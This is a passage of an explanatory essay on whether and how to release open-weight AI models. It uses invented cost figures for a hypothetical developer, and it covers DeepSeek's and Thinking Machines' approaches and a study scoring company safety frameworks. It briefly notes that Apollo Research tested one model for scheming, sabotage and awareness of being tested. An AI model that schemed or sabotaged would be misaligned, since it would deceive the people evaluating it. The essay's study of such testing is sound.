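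L2 has a smaller gap, because only L3 models need a recorded margin. DeepSeek could therefore publish an L2 model whose estimated risk was just below the red line. It would make more sense to base the margin on how uncertain the estimate is, since a model's rank among its competitors doesn't show how close it is to causing a disaster.

The tiers can therefore ratchet upward, mainly when other developers publish more dangerous models. DeepSeek could fix most of this by checking every model against the red line, though models far below it would need only a brief check. It would also have to state where the line is. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of numerical limits, so outsiders might not notice if the line moved.

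Once a competitor's model has pushed hospital shutdowns above eight a year, a fixed ceiling would stop Birch from publishing an equivalent model, even though withholding it might not prevent any shutdowns. This drawback is easier to justify for pandemics than for hospital shutdowns, because a developer that wrongly believed its release made no difference could contribute to millions of deaths. For lesser harms, a regulator, but not the developer, could grant exceptions after an independent review.

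The ceiling should also limit harm rather than the model's ability. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* treats society's resilience as part of the threshold, so the same model can be too dangerous to release in one year and acceptable in another. If hospitals improve their defenses, developers can publish more capable models without exceeding eight shutdowns a year.

### How Thinking Machines judged Inkling

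Inkling was not among the most capable models, so Thinking Machines mainly compared it with open-weight models that people could already download. The company said it was "important but not sufficient" to find that a model doesn't advance the frontier of dangerous capability. It also considered whether harmful abilities would become meaningfully easier to use because Inkling could handle images and sound, was easy to customize, or was accessible.

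A model can add risk this way without beating any existing model on a test. Suppose Birch's model is no better at attacking hospitals than today's best open-weight model but runs on a laptop. If that led criminals to make 1,500 attempts a year instead of 1,000, shutdowns would rise from four to six even though the success rate stayed at 0.4%. Birch's model would then do more harm than Alder's, which is better at finding flaws.

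Thinking Machines gathered three kinds of evidence. Its own staff tested the model's dangerous knowledge and skills, its responses to harmful requests, and its handling of harmful text, images and audio in 17 languages. The company also retrained the model to estimate the worst it could do, much as Wallace and colleagues had done with gpt-oss. Four outside organizations had early access:

| Tester | What it examined |
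|---|---|
| Scale AI | General misuse |
| Handshake AI | Conversations with vulnerable users, including about self-harm and eating disorders |
| FAR.AI | Cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested |

In the company's own tests, Inkling performed in line with other open-weight models. This supports the conclusion that it added little risk, but doesn't show that the existing risk was acceptable.

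Thinking Machines also recommends opening access in stages, starting with vetted defenders and researchers and widening it only when the evidence supports it. The stages don't have to end in publishing the weights. Inkling skipped most of them, because the company released its weights the day it introduced the model. The company was more cautious with the smaller Inkling-Small, planning to release its weights only after further testing, Axios reported. Publishing immediately was defensible for a model that added little to what was already available, but Inkling's release therefore didn't test the staged approach.

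Thinking Machines published its explanation on July 31, sixteen days after it released the weights, so outsiders who found a mistake in it could influence the next release but not this one. The company acknowledges that the explanation isn't a complete standard. It hadn't yet settled what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next, how uncertainty should affect that choice, or what should make it stop. It promised a more detailed framework.

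### Alder's decision

Alder can publish its model's weights on January 1, offer hosted access, or withhold the model. It expects a competitor to publish an equal model after six months, and estimates that its own safeguards would block 90% of the extra help a hosted model could give criminals. Each shutdown costs $50 million. All the figures are invented. The benefits in the table cover what researchers, businesses and hospitals would gain before the competitor's model arrived, but for now they leave out repairs to hospital software.

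| Choice | Shutdowns added | Cost of the added shutdowns | Benefits | Benefits minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | 0.5 | $25 million | $30 million | $5 million |
| Offer hosted access | 0.05 | $2.5 million | $20 million | $17.5 million |
| Withhold the model | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Publishing does more good than harm, but hosted access is better. To overturn this conclusion, someone would have to show that publishing the weights brings over $22.5 million more in benefits than hosted access does, for example by letting hospitals keep patient data on their own machines. Starting with hosted access also lets Alder publish later, an advantage the table doesn't include.

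The estimates could be wrong, so Alder repeats the calculation with different ones. The most important is the success rate, meaning the share of attempts that end in a shutdown. Alder estimates that its model raises this from 0.4% to 0.5%. If the true rate with its model is 1%:

**shutdowns added by publishing = 1,000 × (0.01 − 0.004) × 0.5 years = 3.0**

| What changes | Shutdowns added by publishing | Shutdowns added by hosted access | Publishing: benefits minus cost | Hosted access: benefits minus cost |
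|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.05 | $5 million | $17.5 million |
| The true success rate is 1% | 3.0 | 0.3 | −$120 million | $5 million |
| The lag is twelve months | 1.0 | 0.1 | $10 million | $35 million |
| Both | 6.0 | 0.6 | −$240 million | $10 million |
| Defenders repair software | 0 | −0.45 | $30 million | $42.5 million |

Doubling the lag doubles both the harm and the benefits, because the public has the model for twice as long before it would otherwise have had an equal one. The ranking of the options therefore stays the same. A higher success rate increases only the harm, which makes publishing much worse than withholding.

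The last row uses the repairs from the earlier example, which cut the success rate by 20% after six months. If Alder withheld its model, defenders would start those repairs only when the competitor's model arrived. Starting in January prevents half a shutdown later in the year, which equals the harm from publishing and exceeds the harm from hosted access. This assumes that hosted access would reach the same defenders as publication.

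Alder needs to be very sure of its estimate of the success rate before it publishes. Even a 4% chance that the true rate is 1% would bring the expected cost of publishing to $30 million, equal to its benefits. Hosted access is less sensitive to errors. At the original success rate, it is the best choice as long as Alder's safeguards block more than 40% of the added help. If the true rate is 1%, the safeguards have to block about 87% for hosted access to be better than withholding, so the assumed 90% leaves little room for error.

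Alder also sets a ceiling of eight shutdowns a year. Publishing would bring the yearly rate to five if Alder's estimate is right, but to ten if the true success rate is 1%. Alder could leave a margin by requiring the upper end of its estimated range to stay below eight. The weights would then fail if that range included ten. The lag doesn't affect this test, so Alder can't pass it by predicting that a competitor will soon be just as dangerous.

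On these figures, Alder should offer hosted access now and reconsider publication when it has better evidence.

### What an outsider needs to see

If Alder announced only that it had "carefully weighed the risks", nobody could tell whether it had made this calculation or a worse one. A useful report would let readers replace any number they doubt and see whether the decision changes. The table lists what such a report requires.

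| Part of the report | Alder's entry | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| The act | Offer hosted access from January 1, instead of publishing the weights or withholding the model | Whether Alder considered the realistic alternatives |
| The baselines | One shutdown a year without modern AI, and four with today's best open-weight model | Whether a stronger open-weight model was already available |
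| The evidence | A trial in which the share of networks with a usable flaw rose from 40% to 50%, and attacks on the safeguards | Who took part, which tools they had, and whether others get similar results |
| The assumed lag | Six months, with the forecast's date and reasons | When an equal model actually appears |
| The uncertainty | A true success rate of up to 1% is possible | Whether the decision survives the worst plausible figures |
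| Who decided | The people who approved the decision, and anyone who objected | Whether anyone independent could have stopped it |
| What would change the decision | Safeguards that block less than 87% of the added help, or new evidence that published weights stay below the ceiling | Whether Alder acts when this happens |

The last entry uses the stricter 87% because Alder can't rule out the higher success rate.

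Alder shouldn't publish everything, because details of the flaws that participants found would help criminals attack hospitals. Alder could give those details to an outside reviewer and publish the reviewer's conclusions, along with a description of what the reviewer saw.

Describing what a review covered matters because readers may assume it covered more. OpenAI gave outside reviewers an early draft of its gpt-oss study. METR (2025) assessed the method OpenAI had used to find out whether retraining could make the model dangerous. It did not fully assess the model's abilities or evaluate whether releasing its weights was a good idea. OpenAI could therefore cite METR's review as support for its method, but not as approval of its decision.

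DeepSeek has promised some of the information in the table. In each release's model card, it will confirm that it assessed the model under the policy, list the risk areas it covered, summarize the test results, including any from outsiders, and explain its decision. The card doesn't have to include an assumed lag or a statement of what would change the decision. L3 models most need outside checking, but DeepSeek hasn't committed to publishing its full analysis of their safety margin, so outsiders would see less of the evidence for them than for other releases.

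### What companies usually leave out

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have improved a great deal by copying one another.

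Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how anyone would measure them. Alder would have the same problem if it promised in its report to keep shutdowns "acceptably low" instead of below eight a year. Outsiders couldn't tell whether it had kept the promise, and Alder could change what it meant by the phrase without editing the report.

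The frameworks were also unclear about who decides. Companies often said they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, without specifying who had the final say or could veto a release. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was 0%, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit, in which staff check whether the company follows its own rules.

These scores measure written commitments, not how carefully companies behave. A company might run excellent tests despite having a vague framework, or ignore a detailed one. The researchers also chose a demanding standard, based on a framework that several of them had helped to write. But they published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so a company can challenge a particular judgment. Several companies have since revised their frameworks, so the totals are a poor guide to how each would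 score today.

Vague commitments can also make the law harder to enforce. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. If a developer promises only to "consider" a pause, it would be hard to show that the developer broke its promise.

Systematic comparisons between open-weight models and existing tools are also still rare, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. It advises developers to report wider uncertainty for published weights than for a hosted model, because the remaining risk depends on whether the model's safety training survives further training by strangers. Evaluators can easily overestimate how long safety training will last. If Alder reported the same uncertainty range for both options, publication would look safer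 than the evidence justified.

Outsiders also need to know when a company changes its rules. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened between versions without a clear explanation, and that the lack of change logs made it hard to tell reasonable updates from lower standards. 刘 cautions that even if the rules stay the same, it remains to be seen whether companies will follow voluntary rules when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

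### Checks after release

Alder can't find out whether it was right just by counting hospital shutdowns. If it published its weights and yearly shutdowns rose from four to five, it would need more than 25 years of data to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the increase from ordinary variation. Competitors would have released many more models by then. Investigators could learn faster if they knew which attackers had used the model, but often they can't tell.

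Checking the estimates behind the decision is more practical. Alder can record when an equal open-weight model appears and compare the date with its six-month forecast. It can also keep hiring people to attack its hosted service and measure how much of the added help the safeguards block. If they blocked 70% instead of 90%, hosted access would add 0.15 shutdowns and still be the best choice at the original success rate. But 70% is below the level in Alder's report, so Alder would have to restrict access until it had strengthened the safeguards or ruled out the higher success rate.

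Developers know much less about how people use weights they have published. DeepSeek plans to follow news reports and research about its released models and to accept reports of problems through its contact channels. These methods are useful but slow, because somebody else has to discover the harm first. Developers can also look for altered copies on public hosting sites, study how people misuse similar hosted models, and share incident reports. Some developers are trying to put identifying marks in a model's weights or output so that investigators can trace them, though people can remove the marks. None of these methods would reveal a gang using a private copy.

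Some changes should lead to new tests even if nobody has reported any harm. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends testing again after a material change to a model's training data, later training, design, tools or method of release. Alder would therefore need new tests before moving from hosted access to publishing the weights, because its earlier results depended partly on safeguards that wouldn't come with them. It should also test again if someone builds a tool that makes the model much better at attacking hospitals.

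How Alder can respond to a wrong estimate depends on how it released the model. If it discovers that the true success rate is 1% while the model is still hosted, it can restrict access to vetted defenders that day. If it has already published the weights, it can only warn hospitals, help them repair their software and hold back the next model. In both cases it should publish the corrected figure quickly, because other developers may be relying on the old one to judge their own releases.
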